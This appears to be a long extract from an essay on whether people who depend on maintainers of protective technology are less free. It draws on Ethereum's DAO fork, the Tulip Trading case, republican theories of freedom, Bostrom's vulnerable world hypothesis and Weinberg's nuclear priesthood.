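Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together. It also runs programs that people store on it. Although its main purpose is not protection, it is relevant here because some users have exercised their right to fork it, and its leading developers argue in public about how far users depend on them.

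In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO, which ran as a program on Ethereum, raised about $150 million in ether, the network's currency. That June somebody exploited an error in the program and took roughly a third of the ether. The program's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks, which left time to debate a response. Some people wanted to change Ethereum's record so that investors could get their money back. Others replied that the point of a blockchain was that nobody could rewrite it, even to undo a theft.

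Ethereum's developers wrote the change and left users to choose whether to run it. In an online poll that weighted votes by how much ether people held, about 87 per cent of the vote supported the change, but the voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether. The team behind Geth, the most widely used program for running Ethereum, relied on the poll to set the program's default. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July. The opponents kept using the old record under the name Ethereum Classic.

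So the developers could not force anyone to accept the change, but they decided which changes to offer and what would happen to people who expressed no preference. The dissenters, who wanted a record nobody could alter, could leave unusually easily because anyone who held ether before the split now held the same amount on both networks. But most developers and most of the computing power that secured the record stayed with the majority, which made the dissenters' network, Ethereum Classic, easier to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained enough computing power to rewrite parts of its recent history.

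### High priests and kingmakers

Forking has become harder as Ethereum has grown more complicated. On 17 December 2025 Buterin wrote that more people needed to be able to understand the whole system "from top to bottom" (ForkLog, *Vitalik Buterin advocates for simplifying Ethereum*, 2025). A month later, posting as vitalik.eth, he wrote that if a network consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of code and several kinds of advanced cryptography, its users have to trust "a small class of high priests" to tell them what it does. He added that if the existing teams left, new ones would find it extremely hard to reach the same quality.

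Péter Szilágyi, who led the Geth team, was more worried about personal influence. In *One long memo*, which he wrote to the Ethereum Foundation's leaders in May 2024 under his username, karalabe (2024), he claimed that Buterin had "complete indirect control" of Ethereum. He thought Buterin's attention, donations and investments largely determined which projects succeeded. He believed Buterin was surrounded by a "ruling elite" of five to ten people who invested in or advised nearly every successful new project, with one to three venture capital firms behind them.

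Szilágyi also blamed low pay. He had earned $625,000 before tax over his first six years, while the total value of ether rose as high as $450 billion. He argued that the Foundation had driven its most trusted people to look for money elsewhere, and that this led two of its researchers to take advisory posts. He considered the posts a serious conflict of interest, though he didn't think it unreasonable of the researchers to accept them.

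He published the memo in October 2025, after leaving the Foundation. The Block's *Former Ethereum Foundation developer questions Buterin's influence, sparking debate* (2025) reported that Buterin had not commented publicly on it. Buterin did praise Polygon, a company building on Ethereum, after its co-founder joined the criticism and said he was starting to question his own loyalty.

The memo is one insider's account. Szilágyi had a grievance about his pay and gave few examples of the influence he described, but other evidence supports part of his account. *Ethereum, beset by infighting, sags behind other tokens in a bull market* (McGrath, 2025) reports that infighting at the Foundation led a veteran developer to leave the project in January 2025. Buterin said publicly that month that he alone was choosing the Foundation's new leaders until it had a proper board. Szilágyi's claim is much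 better supported for the power to choose the Foundation's leaders or decide which start-ups prosper than for the power to change the code that everyone runs.

He also resented the campaign to get people to run programs other than Geth, and the researchers who kept promoting its latest rival. Ethereum has several such programs, written by separate teams, so users could drop a team that served them badly. Preparing for this makes users safer, though a maintainer may reasonably feel unappreciated when they do it.

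His memo also shows that voice can hurt the insiders who use it. He wrote that each public objection reduced his credibility, and that he doubted he could leave the Foundation without leaving Ethereum altogether. He had turned down very large offers in order to stay. Hirschman thought that such loyalty gives voice more time to work, because loyal members complain for longer before they leave. Szilágyi warned the Foundation for years, but he did not think his warnings had changed much.

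### The walkaway test

Buterin proposes making the developers less necessary. Roberts (2026), in *Ethereum has long talked a big game*, quoted Buterin's New Year's Day call for applications that pass "the walkaway test", meaning they keep running even if their original developers disappear. On 12 January 2026, Buterin extended the test to Ethereum itself. He compared a good application to a hammer, which belongs to its buyer and keeps working whatever happens to the shop. He argued that such applications are impossible if the network they run on needs constant updates from a supplier.

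To pass, Ethereum must be useful with only the features its rules already include. Its developers could then freeze the rules, though they would not have to. Bitcoinist's *Solana Labs CEO Says Ethereum-Style ‘Walkaway’ Thinking Is a Death Wish* lists some of the work he wanted to finish first, including protection against quantum computers, a design that can handle much more traffic, and safeguards to keep control of the network widely spread for decades. After that, nearly all improvements would come from better versions of the programs people run and small adjustments to settings.

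A network could pass this test and still need maintainers, because somebody would have to write those programs and correct their errors. Buterin's "high priests" post contains a more demanding version, in which new teams must be able to take over from the old ones. A frozen network that nobody understood would pass the first version until something broke, and would then fail the second. The second version is the one relevant to the fifth premise, because it concerns whether people can replace their maintainers.

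A simpler design would make it possible to replace the maintainers. CoinDesk (2025) reported that Buterin wanted to bring Ethereum's complexity closer to that of Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, partly because the existing design was hard to maintain and hard for new developers to learn. He has also said that systems keep growing because developers judge a proposal by how much it disturbs the existing rules, which makes it easier to add a feature than to remove one. He wants a regular process for removing features, so that Ethereum has fewer lines of code, relies less on difficult mathematics and has more guarantees that always hold. Users who relied on the removed features might not think the simplicity worth the loss. Roberts thought that Ethereum would need Buterin's continuing leadership to fulfil its promise, so the attempt to do without guardians may depend on him for some years.

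Anatoly Yakovenko, who runs the company behind the rival blockchain Solana, rejected the goal within a week. "Solana needs to never stop iterating," he wrote, in a post that ForkLog's *Solana Founder Criticizes Ethereum’s Development Roadmap* (2026) reproduced. He believes a network will die if it stops changing to suit its users. But he doesn't want Solana to depend on a single group. He said users should count on there always being a next version, though not necessarily from the present teams, and he expected that users might one day vote to pay for computers that write the code. That would remove the shortage of programmers, but it would still be unclear who could tell whether the new code was safe.

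### Freezing the rules before a new attack

Each change to a system might introduce a fault, while a system that never changes can't respond to a new attack. Suppose developers make n changes a year, each with a probability f of causing a disaster. If they freeze the system instead, there is a probability a each year that someone finds an attack that only new code can stop, and a probability r that nobody is left who can write it in time. Assume that active maintainers would always manage it. For small probabilities, freezing is then safer when

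a × r < n × f

Suppose a system changes ten times a year and each change has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing disaster. The risk from changing it is then about 2 per cent a year. Suppose also that a new attack has a 5 per cent chance of appearing each year. If there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody can respond, freezing the system carries a 3 per cent risk, so changing it is safer and Yakovenko is right. If the code is simple enough for strangers to learn quickly, and that chance falls to 20 per cent, the risk drops to 1 per cent and freezing is safer. These figures are invented, and they leave out the value of new features, which matters most to Yakovenko. Simplicity also makes each change less likely to go wrong, so it would help a network that never stops changing.

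Quantum computing is a foreseeable new means of attack. Ethereum's users prove that they own their ether with digital signatures, which a powerful enough quantum computer could forge. If the developers had frozen the rules in 2020, someone would now have to unfreeze them. Buterin plans to add the protection first and freeze the rules later, but the protection may not last. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke a promising method of quantum-resistant encryption in about an hour on an ordinary processor. The method relied on isogenies, mathematical objects that Buterin singled out in his January post as something nobody understands. A network that had frozen its rules around that method would have needed skilled maintainers the same week.

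Even if the code for the switch works, owners still have to move their money to accounts with the new signatures, and some have died or lost their keys. Somebody must decide whether to lock those old accounts or leave them open to theft by anyone with a quantum computer. People who disagreed about The DAO would probably disagree about that too, and no one in a frozen system has the authority to settle it.

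### Duties in place of exit

If people cannot leave, the law might require maintainers to look after them. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, tried to establish such a duty in England. It said it owned bitcoin worth about $4 billion in April 2021 and had lost the secret keys to it in a hack. It wanted the developers of four bitcoin networks to write a patch to restore its control. A High Court judge found in 2022 that it had no realistic case, but in February 2023 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed the claim to go ahead.

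The question was whether the developers were fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act for another person in a relationship of trust and owes that person single-minded loyalty. Lord Justice Birss (2023), in *Tulip v Van der Laan*, reasoned that developers make decisions on behalf of everyone who owns bitcoin, so they arguably have a duty not to add a feature that benefits themselves and endangers the owners. A duty to fix reported bugs would go further. But an owner who finds a bug and writes the repair still can't install it in the official code, because only the developers hold the password. Birss thought it arguable that they must use that exclusive power. Tulip's demand for a patch to rescue one owner went further still, and he accepted that it would significantly extend the law.

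In their defence, the developers said that they were part of a large, shifting group of contributors, and that the computers running the network would reject the patch, perhaps splitting the network in two (a fork). Tulip answered that a split would happen only if some developers refused to cooperate, and that a court order would bind the ones in control. The judges could not settle this without a trial, but Birss wrote that if bitcoin's decentralised governance "really is a myth", there was much to be said for the duty. That reasoning implies a stronger case for legal protection when users' right to leave is less effective.

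The High Court judge had pointed out that some owners would not want anyone to be able to move bitcoin without its keys, so the developers could hardly be loyal to all of them. This objection matters in any pluralist society. Birss replied that trustees often make decisions that favour one beneficiary over another and are still trustees. Maintainers can therefore owe loyalty to people who disagree with each other. The duty would stop them from serving themselves but give them little guidance about whose wishes to follow.

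The trial never took place. Wright had long claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. In a related case, *COPA v Wright*, Mellor (2024) recorded that he had announced on 14 March 2024 that Wright was not Nakamoto. Tulip dropped its case on 16 April, as a deadline for disclosing documents approached, and became liable for the developers' costs. Wortley (2024), whose law firm represented Wright's opponents, noted in *COPA v Wright* that the judge had found forgery "on a grand scale". The claimant's dishonesty has no bearing on whether an honest user should have a claim, and the case left that question open.

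Lawyers warned that a victory for Tulip could expose anyone who had written open-source code to enormous claims from strangers. New Law Journal (2023) called this a major deterrent to such work. No BS Bitcoin's *Craig Wright Discontinues Tulip Trading Case in Major Win for Bitcoin Developers* quotes the Bitcoin Legal Defense Fund, which backs developers in such cases and is not neutral, as saying that some developers stop contributing when they feel threatened. This seems plausible for maintainers who would bear the legal risk without being paid. The High Court judge had thought it unrealistic to argue that developers must stay and keep making updates. A volunteer could therefore avoid future duties by resigning, which would leave the users the law meant to protect with no one to maintain the software.

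A duty not to exploit users would deter far fewer people, because an honest volunteer could meet it with almost no effort. It would have covered Jia Tan's backdoor in xz, though nobody knew whom to sue. A duty to make repairs is a real burden, and it would be fairer to impose it only on maintainers who accept payment for the work. Neither duty would have done much about Heartbleed. OpenSSL's volunteers had been loyal, and the 1996 judgment from which Birss took his definition of a fiduciary also held that someone who loyally does their best does not break a duty of loyalty, even if they are incompetent.

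## Does depending on well-meaning protectors make people less free?

As far as anyone knows, OpenSSL's volunteers never used their position against the people who relied on them. According to the argument, those people's freedom still depended on the volunteers' good will. Whether this made those users less free depends on what freedom is.

### Three ideas of freedom

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished two ideas of liberty. People have negative liberty, or non-interference, to the extent that nobody obstructs their choices, and positive liberty to the extent that they are masters of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives the example of an addicted gambler who wants to quit. He has the negative liberty to stop because nobody forces him to gamble, but he has positive liberty only if he manages to act on his wish.

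Berlin distrusted positive liberty because people in power can claim to know what others really want. He accepted that coercion might sometimes benefit the person coerced, but he rejected the claim that "if it is my good, then I am not being coerced". Maintainers can easily slip into this reasoning. A security team that forces an update on a hospital may believe that the nurses would want it if they understood the danger. Even if that is true, the team has interrupted the nurses' work without asking them.

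If freedom means non-interference, people lose none of it when maintainers could misuse their position but don't. The answer is less clear if freedom means positive liberty, or control over one's own life. A shopkeeper who can't check her own encryption isn't in charge of it, but she may have more control over the rest of her life because she doesn't have to think about encryption.

The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived a third idea of freedom, called non-domination, which they trace to ancient Rome. It holds that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to obstruct their choices, even power that goes unused. Its supporters are known as republicans, after the Roman republic. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. Republicans consider him unfree because he does as he likes only with his master's permission. They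 argue that a nicer master would improve his life, but only a change in law or custom could make him freer. If freedom were non-interference, he would already be largely free, and he would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay out of trouble.

Maintainers have far less power than a slave's master, who can control almost everything the slave does. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, accepts that not all power of this kind is seriously objectionable. He is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, meeting others and managing their own affairs. Many people now do all of this online, so their basic liberties depend partly on encryption.

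### The republican argument

Applied to maintainers, the republican view gives this argument:

- (a) People are less free if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with their basic liberties.
- (b) Maintainers can withdraw or reshape the protection on which those liberties depend.
- (c) Doing so is interference.
- (d) The protected do not control this power.

If all four premises are true, the protected are less free even when maintainers behave perfectly.

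Premise (b) is the least controversial, although maintainers differ in how much they can withdraw. A company that runs a security service can cut off a customer the same day. OpenSSL's team cannot take back copies people have already installed, but it can stop repairing them or change the next version.

Pettit adds that people have a power to interfere only if they know they have it. A volunteer who doesn't know that hospitals use her code does not dominate their patients, but she might begin to if a hospital wrote to thank her. Odd as it seems, the letter could make patients less free, because she could hardly use the hospital's dependence to get her way before she knew about it.

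### A one per cent chance

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject premise (a). Like some other philosophers, they measure freedom by the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents a person from making (Garnett 2022, *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*). They also count obstacles that people will probably meet later. On their view, a power to interfere reduces freedom in proportion to how likely someone is to use it (discussed in Laborde 2024, *Being Free, Feeling Free*).

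Suppose two teams maintain similar security services. The first is kind and faces no outside checks. The second is less kind, but safeguards stop 95 per cent of its attempts to misuse its position.

| | Kind team, no safeguards | Less kind team, safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it wants to interfere this year | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that it succeeds if it tries | 100% | 5% |
| Overall chance of interference | 1% | 1% |

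According to Carter and Kramer, the two teams' customers are equally free in this respect. Republicans say the first team's customers are less free, because only the team's good will protects them. If both teams became hostile, the chance of interference would rise to 100 per cent for the first team's customers and to 5 per cent for the second's.

Republicans do consider probability, though. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) want safeguards that make interference as unlikely as possible if a powerful person wants to interfere, however unlikely that desire is. So they judge the teams mainly by the second row of the table, while Carter and Kramer judge them by the third.

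Carter and Kramer can also explain much of what is wrong with the slave's position. He may be able to speak his mind or keep his master's favour, but perhaps not both, so he has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free person. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Carter's point that, other things being equal, people under someone's domination are always more likely to face constraints than they otherwise would be. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) stresses that he and Kramer were disputing the meaning of freedom, not the policies that republicans recommend.

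The two sides will often recommend the same policies for protective technology because maintainers change. Suppose a project gets a new maintainer every five years, and each newcomer has a 5 per cent chance of being hostile. After three handovers, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one newcomer was hostile. Lasse Collin's users had good reason to trust him, but that did not protect them from Jia Tan. Someone who cares only about probability should also want safeguards around a kind maintainer, at least if people will rely on the system for decades.

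### Whether any group can dominate

Another objection is that if unused power makes people unfree, nobody can ever be free. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can overpower him alone, though any two can together. If one is ready to attack and the other two refuse to join, the slave clearly depends on those two. Simpson argues that he is also dominated if all three are kind, because he can still do as he likes only with their joint permission, and he would still be wise to keep them happy.

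He then describes a Dalit, a member of India's lowest social group, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Suppose every villager has since rejected the caste system, and the man no longer thinks of danger when he draws water. Only the villagers' convictions protect him, and republicans don't accept good will as a safeguard, so by their own reasoning he is still dominated. But the same reasoning would make everyone dominated, even kings and generals, because everyone lives among people who could combine against them. Public control of the government would not help, since a public strong enough to restrain a government could also crush any individual.

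Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has a power only if it is ready to act together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park past the homes of many people, any two of whom could attack her if they acted together. Even if two of them want to, they can't while neither knows what the other wants and they have no plan to meet. By contrast, white customers in a café in the segregated American South could dominate a Black customer without saying anything, because they all knew that if one told him to leave, the others would help force him out. Pettit later distinguished the possibility that a dangerous group will form from the existence of a group that can already attack.

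This reply works better in some cases than in others. Lovett and Pettit concede that a slave with three kind masters may have good reason to fear them, because they could easily organise, but insist that he is not dominated until the masters have the ability to act together. So the slave could become less free when the masters gain a way to contact each other, even though their feelings about him have not changed. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, prefers Dorothea Gädeke's account, which holds that the ability to interfere at will is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power.

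On any of these accounts, OpenSSL's team would count as ready to act, because its members know each other, have rules for making decisions and are allowed to change the code. Twenty programmers scattered around the world might have enough skill between them to sabotage the internet, but like the strangers who live by the park, they are not ready to act together. So although Simpson's objection is a serious problem for the ideal of a society without domination, it gives little reason to doubt that maintainers hold the kind of power republicans worry about.

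Niko Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls republicans' concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection from invasion and a separate objection to social hierarchy. People who worry about maintainers mostly have the first in mind. A parish that has never heard of Kehrer and Gaynor can't feel inferior to them, and as Pettit reads Kolodny, a person is subordinated only if they are in some way aware of the other's greater power. Kolodny also thinks that unequal power is less objectionable when it covers only a small part of life or is easy to escape.

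Pettit answers with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. He argues that on Kolodny's account, Nora would have no complaint about subordination if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretted his power, even though he could still control her life. The objection seems right where one person has so much power over another. It is less persuasive about Kehrer and Gaynor, two volunteers who maintain encryption software, because it is hard to see what they could make a particular user do.

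### When a volunteer stops

Premise (c) is the weakest of the four. When volunteers stop maintaining a library, they stop providing something that most users never paid for. Kolodny similarly points out that refusing a hitchhiker a lift doesn't seem to interfere with the hitchhiker's choice, even when the refusal is unfair.

For Pettit, people interfere with a choice when they remove one of its options, make an option more burdensome, misrepresent it, or threaten to do any of these. Jia Tan's backdoor would count as interference, because users thought they were installing a compression tool. So would a company's lie about how safe its product is. Pettit's example of a group that could dominate is a team of lifesavers with unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim. If they used that power to keep a swimmer out of the water, they would be interfering with her. If they resigned, she would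 be in more danger, but nobody would be stopping her from swimming.

The difficult cases arise when maintainers threaten to leave in order to control people. An employer who closes a business has not interfered with the workers' speech, but one who fires workers for their political opinions has, because they lose their jobs for speaking. Likewise, maintainers interfere if they threaten to withdraw protection from users who criticise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that republicans worry about people who depend on voluntary charity for much the same reason. A person in great need may have to accept whatever terms the giver sets.

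Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) suggests a stronger reply to the hitchhiker example. Goodin argued that we have special duties to our children, patients and friends because they are especially vulnerable to what we do, whether or not we have promised them anything. Dependence is open to exploitation when power is unequal, the weaker side needs something vital, it can't get it elsewhere, and the stronger side can decide whether to supply it. All four conditions roughly hold between a small parish and the maintainers of its encryption. If the parish's vulnerability entitles it to continued help, a maintainer who quits without warning leaves it worse off than it was entitled to be.

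Goodin's principle seems hard on volunteers, because someone who gives away a useful program would acquire a duty to millions of strangers without agreeing to it. The more useful the program became, the harder it would be to stop maintaining it. But the principle also applies to everyone else who could help, including the companies that make money from the program. They can usually pay for repairs more easily than one tired volunteer can keep making them. The volunteer may therefore owe users little more than a clear warning and some care in choosing a successor. libxml2's maintainer gave such a warning in 2025. Dominic Tarr, however, handed his module to a stranger who then used it to attack people.

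Moral duties would not satisfy a republican in any case, because a conscientious maintainer has the same power to interfere as a careless one. Simpson quotes Pettit's view that someone who believes interfering would be wrong may still do it out of weakness or malice.

Premise (c) should therefore be narrower. Sabotage, deception and threats are interference, but stopping work usually is not. The republican argument then applies much less to a volunteer who quits, even though that may be how users are most likely to lose their protection.

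### Control by the protected

Republicans disagree about what it takes to control a power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think effective, publicly known rules limiting what the powerful can do are enough. Others think the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example of this second kind of control, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only with 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink, he obstructs her choice, but on her instructions.

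Suppose the law required a security company to treat all customers alike, publish its rules and give a year's notice before ending a service. If courts reliably enforced this, the company could no longer interfere at will, and supporters of the first view could say that it no longer dominated anyone. But customers might have had no say in what the law required. The company could still set its alarm threshold at 1 per cent for everybody, and a community that wanted 50 per cent could not make it reconsider.

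Kehrer and Gaynor's users have neither kind of control. A large company's ability to leave does limit the maintainers' power somewhat, and outside overseers might limit it further. Premise (d) is true of most users of volunteer-run software, but less true of a large customer with a contract.

The protected would have to share control, and each person's share would be tiny. Simpson doubts that one vote among millions gives anyone control over a decision. Pettit answers with the "tough-luck test". People who lose a decision should have good reason to think that they would have lost under a fair process anyway, and that they didn't lose because someone in charge was hostile or indifferent to them. Someone whose old computer loses support could accept the loss if users had an equal chance to object and most wanted the team to work on other things. They would have less reason to accept it if the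 team had listened only to Google.

A majority of users could also turn the system against a minority. Pettit thinks this is avoidable if the public can do only certain things together. Drivers collectively prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a way to attack cyclists together. The system could similarly let users vote to dismiss a maintainer but not to remove anyone's protection. This would reduce the danger, though a majority could still use dismissals to frighten the next maintainer into doing what it wanted.

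### Compared with what?

So far the comparison has been with the same protection under better control, but maintainers may make people much freer than they would be with no protection at all. Suppose an unprotected parish has a 30 per cent chance each year of criminals breaking into its accounts. Encryption reduces this to 1 per cent but adds a 1 per cent chance that the maintainers will misuse their position. The total risk is now about 2 per cent, so the parish has much more freedom as non-interference. It is also freer in the positive sense, because it can run its own affairs without constant worry.

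Republicans should usually agree. Pettit expects domination to be widespread where there is no law, because the strong can do what they like to the weak. Without encryption, any competent criminal could interfere with the parish at will, so relying on maintainers replaces thousands of possible masters with a few. *Domination and Enforcement*, another response to Simpson, makes the related point that the state's enforcement of the law may be justified and still be an unfortunate necessity.

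Natural disease is different because a virus has no will, so it can't dominate anyone, and on most accounts it doesn't interfere with anyone's political freedom either. If a vaccine has only one maker, people who need it may gain a possible master where they had none before. They would be foolish to refuse it for that reason, because staying alive matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about parents, whose power over their children is partly uncontrolled. Family life is valuable as a whole, but children's rights improved it by limiting that power. Likewise, the useful question about protective technology is whether people could keep its benefits while giving its maintainers less power.

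### A community that refuses the technology

The Amish, Christian communities in North America that avoid much modern technology, show how people can benefit from a protection that many of them have not adopted. In 2014 measles spread through Amish settlements in Ohio and infected 383 people, about 99 per cent of them Amish. In the affected Amish households, only about 14 per cent of people had received at least one dose of vaccine, compared with more than 88 per cent of other people in Ohio. Health workers vaccinated over 10,000 people, and the disease infected only about 1 per cent of the people in the settlements. In ordinary years, their neighbours' immunity makes measles less likely to reach the Amish.

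Herd immunity takes almost nothing from the Amish's freedom as non-interference, as long as nobody forces them to be vaccinated. It also involves little domination. Their neighbours could stop vaccinating their own children, but there is no sign that they are organised to do so to control the Amish. Pettit is concerned about states that can trap people inside their borders, but he doesn't think that having to live under some state shows that any one state has power over people. Similarly, the Amish can't leave the protection of herd immunity without moving away, but nobody is using it to keep them there.

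The Amish might still object that they wanted to rely on God and each other. Non-domination does not obviously account for this complaint, although Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, notes that Pettit's case for a state neutral between ways of life rests on non-domination. Positive liberty explains the complaint better, because a community that wanted to depend only on itself cannot fully do so. But satisfying the complaint would require the community's neighbours to give up their own protection.

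### A maintainer who can switch off one group

In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a package that helps programs exchange messages, released a version that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. The release was a protest against Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The package was not a protective technology, but the incident showed that one maintainer could aim an update at people in particular countries, whatever they thought of the war.

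Republicans would say that those people were already less free before the update, because the maintainer could have targeted them at any time. Carter and Kramer would say that their freedom depended on how likely the maintainer was to do so. The two views differ less if the maintainer can also identify critics, because a group that risks losing its protection whenever it speaks out can no longer both speak freely and stay safe.

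Pettit's "eyeball test" shows why it matters whether protectors can target particular people. He suggests that people are secure enough when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Many users of open-source software pass this test easily, and some are openly rude to maintainers. They can do this safely partly because a maintainer who weakened the ordinary shared version of OpenSSL to punish one parish would also endanger banks, hospitals and probably the maintainer's own computer. But a company that protects each customer through a separate account can punish one of them without harming anyone else.

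Pettit calls the state's version of this power discriminatory, and his remedy is to require general laws that independent judges apply to everyone alike. For software, the nearest equivalent would be to send everyone the same update. But node-ipc's users all received the same code, which checked where each computer seemed to be and acted accordingly. So someone independent would have to read the update as well as confirm that everyone had the same one.

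### A system nobody can switch off

Removing the off switch would prevent maintainers from threatening to use it. Suppose the disease alarm runs on a network whose rules nobody can change, and it closes public gatherings whenever the chance of an outbreak is above 10 per cent. People would no longer have a master whose moods they need to study, and on Pettit's account only an agent can dominate.

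But if a community wanted a threshold of 50 per cent, its services will be cancelled whenever the estimate is between that and the fixed threshold. It had to accept its designers' judgement once and can never contest it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar society, in which strict, well-known rules govern every detail of life. Nobody there has arbitrary power, but people have hardly any choices, and most of us would not want to live there. So non-domination can't be all that matters about freedom. The community might reasonably prefer a well-meaning maintainer who could change the threshold, even though it would then depend on that person's good will.

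But few systems are impossible to switch off. Ethereum's users rewrote a supposedly permanent record after the theft from The DAO. By Lovett and Pettit's test they were a group ready to act, since they knew what many of the others wanted and had a plan for doing it together. Some people could still switch off a protective system that ran on such a network, and those who depended on it would need to know who those people were.

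## Does competence give a right to decide?

Supporters of guardianship would say that the maintainers should have the power that has so far looked like a problem. Guardianship is rule by those judged most competent, without control by the people ruled. The American political scientist Dahl (1985) thought that decisions about nuclear weapons probably made the best modern case for it, because few decisions are as complex and none could harm more people. He said this in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Chile drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He opposed guardianship, but he didn't think its arguments failed just because brutal regimes had misused them.

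### The ship and its navigator

Plato's best-known argument for guardianship is a story in the *Republic* about a ship. Its owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is somewhat deaf and short-sighted and knows little about sailing. The sailors all want to steer, though none has learned how, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take over the ship and help themselves to its stores. They regard the one person who has studied the stars, winds and seasons as a useless stargazer.

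The owner stands for the people and the sailors for their politicians. The story is persuasive because a ship can sink and the weather doesn't depend on a vote. A passenger who grabs the wheel also endangers everyone else aboard, just as someone who edits OpenSSL's code without understanding it would endanger millions of users.

In 1956 the philosopher Renford Bambrough pointed out that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but not which port the passengers should want to visit. Plato could answer this objection because he believed that philosophers could learn what is good as well as how to achieve it. His argument therefore depends on experts who know which goals are worth pursuing, and knowing a great deal about code or viruses doesn't give anyone that knowledge.

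### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A modern argument for strong protectors can avoid this difficulty by starting from the aim of survival, which nearly everyone shares. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

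Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. States can't watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many mainly pursue their own interests, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves this condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

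This could happen in four ways. Mass destruction might become easy for individuals, as it would if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Powerful states might gain strong reasons to use weapons they already have. Millions of people might each do slight damage for a small private gain. Or a technology that careful people had judged worth using might carry a hidden danger. Bostrom thinks very effective preventive policing is needed mainly against destructive individuals, and strong global governance mainly against dangerous incentives for states.

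The policing would have to be nearly perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of eight billion means over 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss about eight. Civilisation might survive if each of the eight could destroy a city, but not if each could release a disease that killed billions. This is why his "freedom tag" would send video and sound from every wearer to monitoring stations. In his sketch, AI systems and other people also watch the officers who do the monitoring.

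Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He gives one reason to build such a system without concluding that the world should, and says almost nothing about the reasons against, which he considers important and already well known. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which the wrong person might activate. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use, but leaves open how well that would work.

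Bostrom says the hypothesis favours only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as mass murder. A pluralist society can agree to suppress those, but the surveillance cameras would work equally well against acts that people disagree about. Even preventing mass murder involves a disputed trade-off between missing plotters and jailing innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. By the alarm rule, that makes sense only if missing a plotter is at least a hundred times as bad as jailing an innocent person. Surveillance engineers have no special knowledge of how much worse it is.

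If Bostrom is right, somebody may need enormous power, but it doesn't follow that any particular group has a right to it. He says that, under his hypothesis, a single superpower imposing order on everyone else would in theory be enough.

### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, argued in "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy" (*Science*, 1972) that technicians would have to keep nuclear power safe almost for ever. In a version of the argument from November 1972, quoted in Nuclear Green (2016), he divided the system into four parts: mining and refining uranium, running the reactor, transporting and processing radioactive material, and disposing of waste. People would have to look after all four, and the plutonium that reactors produce takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

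Weinberg described a Faustian bargain in which nuclear engineers offered society breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use and could supply energy almost without limit. In return, society would need, in the words reprinted in Nuclear Green (2010), "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. He compared the technicians this would require to the military "priesthood" that guarded nuclear weapons, and The New York Sun's *Alvin Weinberg, 91, Directed Oak Ridge Lab* lists "nuclear priesthood" among his catchphrases. He believed the energy was well worth this commitment, but wrote that nuclear people could take part in society's choice about whether to accept the bargain, not dictate it.

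Later proposals specified where the priesthood would live. *Beyond the Technological Fix* suggested confining nuclear energy to a few large sites as a first step towards a permanent institution. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, Weinberg, in *Salvaging Atomic Age*, described sites surrounded by empty land and, further out, by villages of plant workers. Such villages might pass on skills for generations, so the loss of a few workers would be unlikely to leave a plant without the expertise it needed. Their residents' livelihoods would also depend on keeping the reactors open.

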